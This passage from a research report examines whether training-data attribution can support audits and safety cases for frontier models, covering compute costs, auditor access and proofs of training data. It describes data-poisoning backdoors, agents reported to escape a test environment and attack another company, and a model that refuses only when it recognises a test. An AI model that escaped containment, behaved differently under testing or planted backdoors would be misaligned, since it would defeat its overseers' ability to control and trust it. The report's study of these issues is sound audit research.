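| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGra | 1.95 TB | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
| | LoRIF, smaller tables | 0.36 TB | 223 seconds | 0.26% |
| | LoRIF, larger tables | 1.43 TB | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

The paper reports that LoRIF needs up to 20 times less storage than LoGra, a figure that comes from the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, LoRIF needed about five times less storage, though its results were also better. The paper compares LoRIF with retraining only on GPT-2, so the results for the larger models rely on the one-step test.

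*LoRIF* also claims to make gradient-based attribution "practical at frontier scale". The model sizes partly support this claim, but the amounts of data don't. The 3.8 million examples are about a five-thousandth of the 20 billion documents in the hypothetical corpus. *LoRIF* cuts each example off at 512 tokens, so together they contain at most about 1.9 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the corpus's total.

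Processing them still took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 processors, nearly all of it spent computing gradients. Scaled up to a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the same work would take 6,200 to 6,700 processor-years, close to the estimate from dattri-LLM's speeds. LoRIF does not reduce this computation. The paper acknowledges that the gradient pass remains computationally demanding and that the method hasn't been tested on pretraining data.

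Storage would be manageable, since 20 billion documents would take between 1.9 and 7.5 petabytes at the size per example that LoRIF used for Apertus-70B. The claim that attribution is practical is therefore reasonable for a frontier model's fine-tuning data, but for pretraining data a developer would still have to pay for roughly a second training run.

### The Convergence Analysis estimate

Cheng and colleagues reached a similar figure in a report written in mid-2024 for the research organization Convergence Analysis. They estimated that the gradients for a hypothetical corpus of 60 billion sequences would take about 1 petabyte to store, with each gradient compressed to 16,384 numbers. That implies one byte per number, and using two bytes would double the storage. They estimated that the computation would be about equal to one pass of training over the data.

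Queries should be fast, because an approximate search can find similar gradients without reading all of them. By one estimate, the number of search steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. This estimate may be optimistic, since an approximate search can miss some of the most influential documents. Approximate search may also be unnecessary, because 1,000 servers could read every compressed gradient in about 20 minutes.

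Their cost estimate has held up well, but their main worry was accuracy. They pointed out that nobody knew how much accuracy compression would lose on a frontier model or had a good way to measure the loss at that scale. They thought efficient and accurate attribution for frontier models would take at least two more years of research and perhaps as many as five, and the two-year mark has now passed.

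### What cheaper searches leave out

A developer can avoid most of the bill by computing fewer gradients, at the risk of missing the documents that mattered.

**Prefiltering** uses a quick text search to choose candidate documents for each query. Computing gradients for 10,000 candidates, the number Grosse and colleagues used, would take a two-millionth of a run on the hypothetical model. Because the search matches text, it misses influential documents that don't resemble the query, and their gradients are never computed.

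Sampling means computing gradients for only a random part of the corpus. Ten million documents, roughly the scale of Grosse and colleagues' larger searches, would take a two-thousandth of the training run's compute. If a behavior came from 20 particular documents, the sample would have a 99% chance of missing them all. But if 1% of the corpus supported a skill, the sample would contain about 100,000 relevant documents. Sampling is therefore suited to identifying which kinds of text matter, as Matlin and colleagues did for social reasoning, but not to finding a rare source.

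Cutting documents short saves computation in proportion to the text removed. LoRIF kept 512 tokens of each example for Apertus-70B and 1,024 for OLMo-3-7B. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a 512-token limit would leave at least 48% of the text unsearched. The loss could be worse for long reasoning examples, where the conclusion comes at the end.

Tracing only the fine-tuning data is the most useful of these savings. Processing ten million examples of 1,000 tokens would take a two-thousandth of the compute of a training run, and their projected gradients would fit in 1.3 terabytes. Cheng and colleagues add that a developer could then compress the gradients less and compare every one with the query. Even MAGIC becomes practical, with each query taking 0.15% to 0.25% of the pretraining compute.

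Quirke and colleagues applied the attribution method MAGIC to a 7-billion-parameter model from which earlier researchers had tried to exclude dangerous biological knowledge. They fine-tuned small add-on matrices on 130 million tokens, mostly related to such knowledge, and traced the model's performance on a biosecurity test to those tokens. They combined performance on all the test questions into one number, so they needed only one backward pass. When they retrained without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

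This approach leaves all the pretraining data unsearched. If fine-tuning only brought out something the model had already learned, the investigator would find the examples that brought it out but miss the pretraining documents the model learned it from. The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning also go unsearched unless the developer saved them.

Collecting gradients during training saves computation and can still cover every document. The training program computes gradients anyway, and Quirke and colleagues estimate that recording them adds 17% to the running time, compared with 100% for a separate pass. However, the developer has to decide to record them before training starts. Each gradient also comes from the model at the time it processed that document, so gradients for the earliest documents come from a model that had learned almost nothing. Methods that follow the training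 run can use such gradients, but standard influence functions need gradients from the finished model.

### The largest published runs

The record for attribution depends on whether one counts the model or the data. These appear to be the largest published runs of gradient-based methods:

| Work | Parameters | Data searched | Approximate operations for the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 110 billion | 512 sequences, 262,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
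| *LoRIF* | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, up to 1.9 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | About 10 million pretraining passages, 5 billion tokens | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | All 365 million passages in C4, 160 billion tokens | 8 × 10²¹ |

The largest model has 110 billion parameters, but that run was a speed test, and nobody checked whether its scores were accurate. Apertus-70B is the largest model for which researchers tested the scores, using the single extra training step. Chang and colleagues searched by far the most data, with a much smaller model. Their run also took the most computation, but the gradient pass for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model would take about 15,000 times as much.

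## The access an outside auditor would need

Chang and colleagues could search all of C4 because it is public and they had trained the model themselves. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually starts with prompt access and whatever explanation the developer chooses to give. How far the auditor can trace a behavior depends on what else the developer provides.

### Five levels of access

Each row of this table assumes that the auditor also has everything in the rows above it.

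| The auditor gets | Methods this allows | What the auditor can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | None that identify training examples, though public text can stand in for the corpus | How often the behavior occurs |
| A searchable index of the corpus | BM25, exact matching, CodeTracer | Whether the corpus contains a matching text |
| The parameters and the full corpus | Gradient similarity, influence functions, TrackStar, one extra training step | Which examples the finished model is most sensitive to |
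| Checkpoints, optimizer states, data order and random seeds | TracIn, SOURCE, the formula for AdamW | When an example had its effect, and whether the recorded data leads from one checkpoint to the next |
| The training code and enough compute to retrain | Leave-one-out retraining, datamodels, MAGIC | Whether the behavior disappears without the data |

MAGIC is in the last row because one query takes several times as much compute as training the model.

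The parameters alone aren't enough for attribution, because every method in the table also needs candidate texts to score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes three cumulative levels of access: "black-box" access to outputs, "gray-box" access to some of the model's internals, and "white-box" access to all its activations, parameters and architecture. It puts training data, source code and logs under a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which it describes as highly limited at present. An auditor could therefore have full white-box access and still be unable to trace the model's behavior to its training data.

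More access doesn't always produce a better audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors. They varied the size of the auditor, the number of questions it could ask, and how many of the audited model's layers it could see. In estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, extra questions and a larger auditor mattered more than seeing inside the classifier. In detecting lies by language models, seeing one hidden layer helped a lot, but seeing more layers added little.

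Goyal and colleagues didn't test attribution, where such trade-offs are probably less favorable. A model's answers contain only fragments of its training text, so asking it more questions is a poor substitute for access to the corpus. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the parameters and training data succeeded, while a team limited to the model's outputs failed. Because the successful team had both, the comparison doesn't establish how much each contributed.

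Behavior that comes from reinforcement learning requires more records, because the model wrote much of its own training data. An auditor would need:

- every rollout, with its prompt and the version of the model that wrote it
- the probability that the model gave to each token it chose
- the score from each reward rule, not just the total
- working copies of the graders and the environments
- for any fine-tuning text that a model wrote, the name of that model and its instructions

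With separate scores, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward favored goblins without waiting for the company to investigate. The auditor would also need the working copies, because from logs alone an auditor can only work out what would happen if the later responses stayed the same.

### Why developers keep their data private

When Cheng and colleagues wrote their report in 2024, no leading company had published the training data of a frontier model. Even Meta, which released Llama 3's parameters, kept the data private. They give four reasons for this:

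- Good data makes a better model, so the choice of data is a trade secret.
- Some of the data is licensed, and the developer has no right to pass it on.
- The data may contain personal information, such as users' conversations with a chatbot.
- A published list of sources would invite lawsuits from copyright holders.

Attribution would increase the legal risk. A list of sources shows that a developer used a book, but an attribution score also suggests how much the book contributed to a particular answer, which a plaintiff would find useful. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect most companies to use attribution privately to improve their models.

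Developers publish little about where their data comes from, even in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing how it acquires data, because its documentation for the o3 and o4-mini models mentions only broad categories, such as public information from the internet. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* finds that Anthropic's privacy documentation does not specify the sources used for Claude 4.

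Cheng and colleagues think a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is more likely to disclose its smaller dataset than a frontier developer is to disclose its whole corpus. Attribution also takes far less compute on fine-tuning data, so an auditor could reasonably ask for that data first.

### What outside evaluators get today

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models rather than examined how companies trained them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, selected evaluation results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

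In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training.

The following month, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about training is commercially sensitive, so it is showing that information to evaluators instead. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks sufficient access includes information about how the models were trained.

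The access Anthropic gave METR excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Training data isn't among the exclusions, but two of them could obstruct attribution. If Anthropic trained a model on users' conversations, the rule about customer data might keep an evaluator from seeing those examples. K-FAC and EK-FAC estimate curvature layer by layer, so an evaluator who isn't allowed to know the model's layers would have to rely on Anthropic's own software.

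OpenAI named four outside assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms for two of the assessors that would allow some tracing. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. For this it will receive "relevant training data", selected checkpoints and records of changes made during training. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records.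 This is close to the list of records above, although the quoted terms don't mention separate reward scores or working graders.

The word "relevant" is a problem for attribution, because the method is meant to find out which data was relevant. If OpenAI selects the data, the assessor can trace behavior only to sources that OpenAI already suspects. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) METR has said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying the same question.

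These terms are still better than those of the investigation into the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company in July. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation as three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

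Evaluators also need permission to publish what they find. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. In a report on attribution, the redacted part could easily be the name of the influential source, in which case readers would learn that METR had traced a behavior but not which source it had traced it to.

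### When the developer runs the queries

A developer could keep the corpus private and run attribution on queries the auditor chooses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that governments could give qualified auditors the right to submit such queries, which would let the auditors examine specific training examples instead of the whole dataset.

Similar access already exists for data about how people use AI. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations in 2026 without receiving the raw transcripts.

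Cheng and colleagues propose two ways to make the results of attribution queries easier to share. A developer could return only the source of an influential document, such as a book's title, or could remove results that it isn't allowed to disclose. A title alone would not let the auditor judge whether the match makes sense. Removing results is worse, because the next documents move up the list and the auditor can't tell that any are missing. It would be better to leave each hidden document in its place with its score, so that the auditor at least knows how much of the list is private.

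Even with such a rule, the auditor would have to trust the developer not to manipulate the results. There are several ways to do this:

**Leaving documents out.** The developer can omit a folder from the search. The ranking of everything else would still be correct.

A developer can make a document rank low in an attribution analysis without falsifying any numbers. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the choice of loss function alone determined whether one document ranked near the top or almost last. Both losses are defensible, so a developer could try several versions and report the most convenient result.

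A developer can mislead an auditor by running the search on a different checkpoint or a slightly different prompt. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a related trick, in which a developer reports a classifier's response to one input as its response to another. Detection depended on seeing inside the model, and the early layers helped most. Their classifiers were small, but the result suggests that auditors who see only final answers are easy to deceive this way.

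Adding copies of a document before training makes each copy look less important. In the earlier example about a bridge, every further copy would divide each page's influence score by ten, even though the model would give the date more reliably. A developer who paraphrases documents to enlarge a small dataset could cause the same distortion by accident.

Fixing the method, settings and checkpoint before anyone sees the results would prevent the developer from choosing convenient settings. The auditor could also ask the developer to recompute the scores of randomly chosen documents under supervision. This would catch widespread falsification but not falsification of a few scores. If the developer had falsified the scores of 20 documents out of 20 billion, a million random checks would have only a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

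Planted documents would be a stronger test. Before training, the auditor would write some documents about invented facts, as the attribution benchmarks do, and the developer would mix them into the data. Later, the auditor would query those facts among many others. If the planted documents didn't rank near the top, either the method would be too weak or the developer would be hiding something. The test wouldn't catch a developer who could recognize the planted documents and treat them honestly while manipulating everything else.

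An auditor who has the model's parameters can check some results directly by running one extra training step, but only for the documents the developer returned.

### Working in a secure facility

The auditor could instead run the search in a place the data can't leave. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a version of this for checking whether a training run followed agreed rules. The developer loads the training records onto a computing cluster that both sides have inspected. To protect its secrets, the developer verifies that the cluster can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage. The auditor runs the checks there and takes away only the conclusions.

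This arrangement removes most opportunities to manipulate scores, since the auditor chooses the settings and runs the software. The auditor still has to trust that the files in the facility are the ones the developer used for training, and a missing folder would be no easier to detect than before.

Embedded evaluators work in a weaker version of such a facility, because the company owns the computers. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These measures would protect trade secrets, but being watched might discourage an evaluator from pursuing an awkward question.

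Time is another obstacle. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so much material to review in six days that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. A gradient pass over a pretraining corpus could take weeks even on a frontier developer's hardware, so an auditor would need to stay for a long time and use a large share of the company's processors.

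### Proving which data produced the model

Neither arrangement solves the problem of missing data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a solution called a proof of training data, which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of parameters.

Such a procedure usually begins with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short string of digits. Changing one character of the text changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. To commit to a dataset of four documents, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those two results together:

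root = h( h( h(A), h(B) ), h( h(C), h(D) ) )

The developer publishes only the root, which reveals nothing useful about the documents. To prove later that document C was in the dataset, the developer shows C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches the published one. For 20 billion documents, the proof needs at most 35 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

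The root proves only that the dataset hasn't changed since the developer published it. To connect the data to the model, the developer also saves checkpoints, the training settings and the order of the data. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints and retrains from the earlier one on the recorded batches. If the result differs too much from the later checkpoint, the record is false. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to control training data, would use this test to catch a developer who trains on a private dataset first and the trust's data afterwards. This works only if the checkpoints go back to the random starting values.

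Checking the whole chain takes as much compute as training the model again, so a verifier would normally check a sample. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 of them. The verifier has a 40% chance of catching hidden data if the developer used it in ten segments, and a 5% chance if the developer used it in only one.

Choi and colleagues add two techniques to this. The first lets the developer prove that it committed to a random seed before training. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could try many seeds and keep the one that gave the result it wanted. The second relies on a model's tendency to overfit temporarily to examples it has just seen, predicting them better than it will later in training. A verifier can therefore test whether a particular example was in the recent data by measuring the model's loss on it at a checkpoint, without repeating any training. They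 report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack known from earlier work on proving that a developer had trained a model.

More recent proposals record the training run in greater detail. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger with an entry for each training step or chosen checkpoint, including the identifiers of the documents in the batch and a commitment to the new parameters. The ledger doesn't verify that the developer carried out the steps correctly, which would require cryptography that takes far more computation. Because it commits to document identifiers, a developer could replace a document's contents and keep its identifier, unless the identifier is derived from the text.

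*Training Witnesses* (2026) commits to the parameters, optimizer state and data at every step, and lets verifiers challenge some of the steps later. The data commitment lets them check any fragment of the training text, and the parameter commitment is designed to make it easy to link a checkpoint to its recorded fingerprint.

All these schemes have difficulty detecting small changes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early version of the idea, assumes that repeating the training always gives exactly the same result. But on large clusters, tiny rounding differences can add up, so a verifier has to tolerate some mismatch. A few poisoned documents might change the parameters by less than that tolerance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* also warns that repeating a run exactly is technically hard, especially in reinforcement learning with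 a learned reward model.

A valid proof of training data shows which text the developer used but not where the text came from, so the poisoned answers from *Phantom Transfer*, which looked like ordinary short answers, could pass every check. It also doesn't show whether the attribution scores are right. An outsider who can only send prompts still can't tell whether the public model has the verified parameters.

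Still, a developer who kept such a proof for verification would have saved most of what an auditor needs for attribution with SOURCE or MAGIC, since both methods rely on the same checkpoints, data order and seeds as the proof.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the embedded evaluations are voluntary, and the main legal duties concern reporting. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53 because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Even if it had, the report would not have given an outsider access to the training data.

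A law that deals with audits, such as Illinois SB 315, gives the auditor access to training data only if it names that data or requires the auditor to certify something that can't be checked without it. To check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, for example, an auditor would need records and interviews but not the training data.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, for most companies, the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from each. This provenance information is very coarse. In the case of the wrong birthday, it might show that the developer had scraped a certain website, but not which pages or whether any of them mentioned Kalai.

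The Commission has stronger powers. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions the training data. The Commission could argue that "additional information" covers part of a corpus, but a developer would probably resist a request for all of it.

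Article 74 of the EU AI Act entitles national authorities to full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems, where they need it for their work. Once the rules for these systems take effect, this will cover systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not general-purpose models as such. Only public authorities have this right, so a private auditor would still need the developer's permission.

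## What a safety case could claim from attribution

Even an auditor with full access to the training data would have to decide what an attribution result proves. Safety engineers handle this kind of problem by writing down each step from the evidence to the conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues build a safety case from claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. If a developer claims to have fixed a model, another failure would rebut the claim, while having tested the fix on only ten questions would undercut it.

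### Five claims

A developer might use attribution to support any of these claims, which run from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main defeater | Do present methods suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given text was in the training data | A text search, plus proof that this corpus produced the model | The developer searched the wrong corpus or an incomplete one | Yes, and without attribution |
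| A given set of examples contributed to an observed failure | High influence scores, confirmed by retraining without the set | The examples resemble the failure but didn't cause it | Often for fine-tuning data, rarely for pretraining data |
| Removing or changing the examples corrected the failure | Retraining on the changed data, with controls and new tests | The failure persists in situations nobody tested | Yes for fine-tuning data, within the range of the tests |
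| The model's safe behavior comes from the data meant to produce it | Retraining without that data, plus tests in unfamiliar situations | The model behaves safely for some other reason | No |
| Nothing in the data teaches a given dangerous behavior | A search that would find every text, or combination of texts, that teaches it | The search missed a few documents | No |

A claim that examples contributed to a failure is easier to confirm than to refute. If the failure disappears when the developer retrains without the suspected examples, but persists when the developer removes random ones instead, the suspected examples almost certainly contributed. If the failure persists without them, they may still have contributed, because other examples could have taught the model the same thing. For pretraining data, the developer would usually have only the influence scores, because retraining a frontier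 model once costs as much as the original run.

The claim about safe behavior is harder to support because it concerns the reason for the behavior. A developer might trace a model's refusals to the examples that were meant to teach it to refuse. But a model that refuses only when it recognizes a test might well have learned from the same examples, so attribution would give the same reassuring result for both. Retraining without those examples may not help either. When Luo and colleagues deleted the examples with the most influence on refusals, the model still refused nearly as often.

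*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds agreement in the literature on three types of safety argument for frontier AI. A developer can argue that the model can't do the harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that the model wouldn't try (alignment). A claim that attribution traces safe behavior to its intended source would belong in an alignment argument. The paper agrees with Balesni and colleagues, who take the more cautious approach of assuming that the model is misaligned and making no alignment argument. A developer who follows them has no use for the attribution claim. Attribution also adds little to a control argument, because a safeguard has to work wherever the behavior came from.

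### One claim as a full argument

The strongest claim that present methods can support is that a developer corrected a failure by changing the data. A made-up case shows what the argument would look like.

A hospital fine-tunes a language model on 200,000 example conversations so that it can answer patients' questions. Testers notice that the assistant sometimes tells patients who have missed a dose of medicine to take a double dose next time, which can be dangerous. The hospital investigates in five steps:

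1. **Measure the failure.** The assistant recommends a double dose in answer to 120 of 1,000 questions about missed doses.
2. **Trace it.** The query is the average log-probability of the dangerous advice on 50 other questions. An influence function ranks the 200,000 conversations by their effect on this number. Staff read the top 500 and find 180 from one supplier that tell customers to double up on missed vitamins.
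3. **Change the data.** The hospital removes the 180 conversations.
4. **Retrain.** It fine-tunes the original model again with the same settings and the remaining data in the same order.
5. **Test again.** It asks 1,000 new questions about missed doses.

It also retrains some models for comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | Answers that recommend a double dose, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 118 |
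| Unchanged, with three other random seeds | 109 to 131 |
| 180 random conversations removed | 115 |
| The 180 vitamin conversations removed | 0 |

The safety case can now claim that the assistant no longer recommends double doses. The evidence is the zero in the last row, and the argument is that the new questions resemble the ones patients ask. A supporting claim is that the change in the data produced the improvement. The other rows support this by showing that neither chance nor removing an arbitrary 180 conversations has a similar effect. The hospital should also repeat its other safety tests, in case the change in the data made something else worse.

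This evidence comes from the retraining test, not the influence scores. If a nurse had guessed that the vitamin conversations were to blame, the safety case would be just as strong. Without retraining, the hospital would have no evidence that the failure was gone, even if it had the scores. The retraining test would also expose a bad trace. If the influence function had found only half of the responsible conversations, the retrained assistant would probably still have recommended double doses, and the hospital would have known to keep looking.

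Attribution's role is to find candidate sources. With it, the staff had to read 500 conversations instead of 200,000, and without it they might never have thought to search for vitamins. Knowing the source also helps the staff decide what to test next. If advice about vitamins spread to medicines, it may also have spread to injections or children's doses.

Several defeaters remain. With no failures in 1,000 questions, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate a run of 1,000 good answers would happen about one time in 20:

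(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

If 10,000 patients a year ask about missed doses, up to 30 could still get the dangerous advice. The calculation also assumes the test questions are a fair sample. Patients who write in another language or describe their medicine vaguely may get different answers.

The timing of the test matters too. Luo and colleagues tracked their models throughout fine-tuning and found that rewriting the top-ranked examples often changed behavior a lot early on, but the effect then gradually shrank. A developer who tested only an early checkpoint would overestimate the correction.

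Later fine-tuning can also undo a correction. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. Fine-tuning the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to that material quickly made the safeguard stop working. Deleting conversations is a different kind of change, but the base model may still have learned about double doses in pretraining, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever it fine-tunes the assistant.

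The hospital could have rewritten the 180 conversations to give correct advice, which would probably have worked at least as well. But that would support only the claim that the hospital corrected the failure, not the claim that the original conversations contributed to it.

### Why absence is hard to claim

Suppose the hospital now wants to claim that nothing in its data teaches the assistant to give dangerous advice. The claim fails if the search missed enough documents to teach the behavior, and it can take very few.

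*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The study tested one such behavior, in which the trigger made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

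Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor didn't require more poisoned documents. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

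Reviewers can't rule out so few poisoned documents by reading a sample of the data. If a corpus of 20 billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read about 240 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognize it.

Attribution searches more efficiently but also misses documents. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark of invented facts, EK-FAC found 45% of the 50 documents behind each fact. At the same recall, it would miss about 137 of the 250 poisoned documents.

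Nobody has tested whether 137 documents would keep the backdoor working, a number between the 100 that failed and the 250 that succeeded. To leave fewer than 100, the search would need a recall above 0.6, or above 0.8 if the attacker had planted 500.

The figure of 137 depends on several assumptions:

- The investigator already knows the trigger and can use it in the query.
- The investigator removes the 250 documents that rank highest, which requires knowing how many to look for.
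- A recall measured on a small fine-tuning dataset also holds for a pretraining corpus.

The last assumption is probably optimistic, because attribution methods have done much worse when searching millions of texts instead of hundreds. But Yu and colleagues' better scoring found far more of the documents in their benchmark, so 0.45 isn't a fixed limit.

The same recall is much more useful for investigating a known failure, because an investigator needs only a few good leads, whereas a claim of absence requires finding nearly everything. An investigator who saw 113 poisoned documents in the top 250 would recognize the attack at once, and an exact search for the trigger would then find the rest.

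A real backdoor would be harder to find because investigators wouldn't know the trigger, and without it they would have no bad behavior to use as a query. An investigator trying many phrases would learn little from close guesses. When Souly and colleagues used phrases that looked similar to the trigger, their models nearly always behaved normally.

There may also be no single document that shows the behavior. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. The poisoned answers in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments looked harmless individually. A developer could read every document in a corpus like that, judge each one correctly, and still be wrong about what a model would learn from the whole corpus.

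Although 250 documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues suggest that more complex behaviors might need more data. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. A different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. But a safety case that claims absence has to show that the number of documents needed to teach a behavior is larger than the number the search could have missed, and for most dangerous behaviors nobody knows either number.

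### Controlling what goes in

Filtering the data before training and then testing for a dangerous ability is a better way than tracing to show that a model lacks that ability. O'Brien and colleagues did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and others on filtered versions.

The strictest filter discarded any training document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. A language model drew up the list from about 24,000 scientific documents. The filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A less strict version, used only in the final stage, sent the suspicious documents to a small classifier, which could keep those it judged harmless.

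Filtering this broadly avoids much of the problem with recall, because a filter can discard many harmless documents to catch the dangerous ones, and the developer loses only some training data. An attribution method, by contrast, has to pick out the few documents responsible. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and saw no drop in the models' general abilities.

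They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

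They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards applied after training. This resistance helps an inability argument because a model that has only learned to hide an ability usually recovers it after a little fine-tuning.

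This evidence has the same form as the hospital's. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on filtered data and compared it with a model trained on the original data. They didn't need to know which of the discarded documents mattered, or to show that the filter had caught every relevant document, because their claim was about what the model could do.

The claim has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker with good data could continue longer. The benchmark also tests factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to build one.

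Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small part of the data, while a model can pick up a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests from almost any part of it. A filter also removes only what its designers thought of, so a list of biological terms would not have caught the documents that taught models to write gibberish.

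Attribution can still help check a filter. A developer could trace which fine-tuning text does the most to restore the missing knowledge, as Quirke and colleagues did, and use the results to improve the filter before the next training run.

### Scoring attribution against certified software

DO-178C's links between requirements and code suggested five tests for any substitute. These scores are rough judgments based on the results in earlier sections:

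| Test | In certified software | Attribution at present | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every requirement and every line of code has a link | A list of top-ranked examples may account for very little of the behavior | Poor |
| Correct | A reviewer can read the code or disable it | Retraining can confirm links to fine-tuning data but is rarely practical for pretraining data | Fair for fine-tuning, poor for pretraining |
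| Repeatable | Two reviewers with the same files find the same requirement | The same method and settings should give much the same ranking, but equally reasonable settings can give a different one | Fair |
| Open to independent checking | The reviewer gets the requirements, code and test results | An outsider with the data and checkpoints could do it, but few outsiders get them | Poor in practice |
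| Detects unintended behavior | Coverage analysis lists code that no test executed | Someone has to suggest a query first, and methods that find queries have worked only in easy tests | Poor |

Developers could improve some of these scores without new research, by letting auditors see the data or by committing to an attribution method and its settings before anyone runs it. Completeness is harder to improve, because even a perfect method can't give a reviewer a short list if a million documents each contributed slightly to a behavior.

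### Whether auditors should use it

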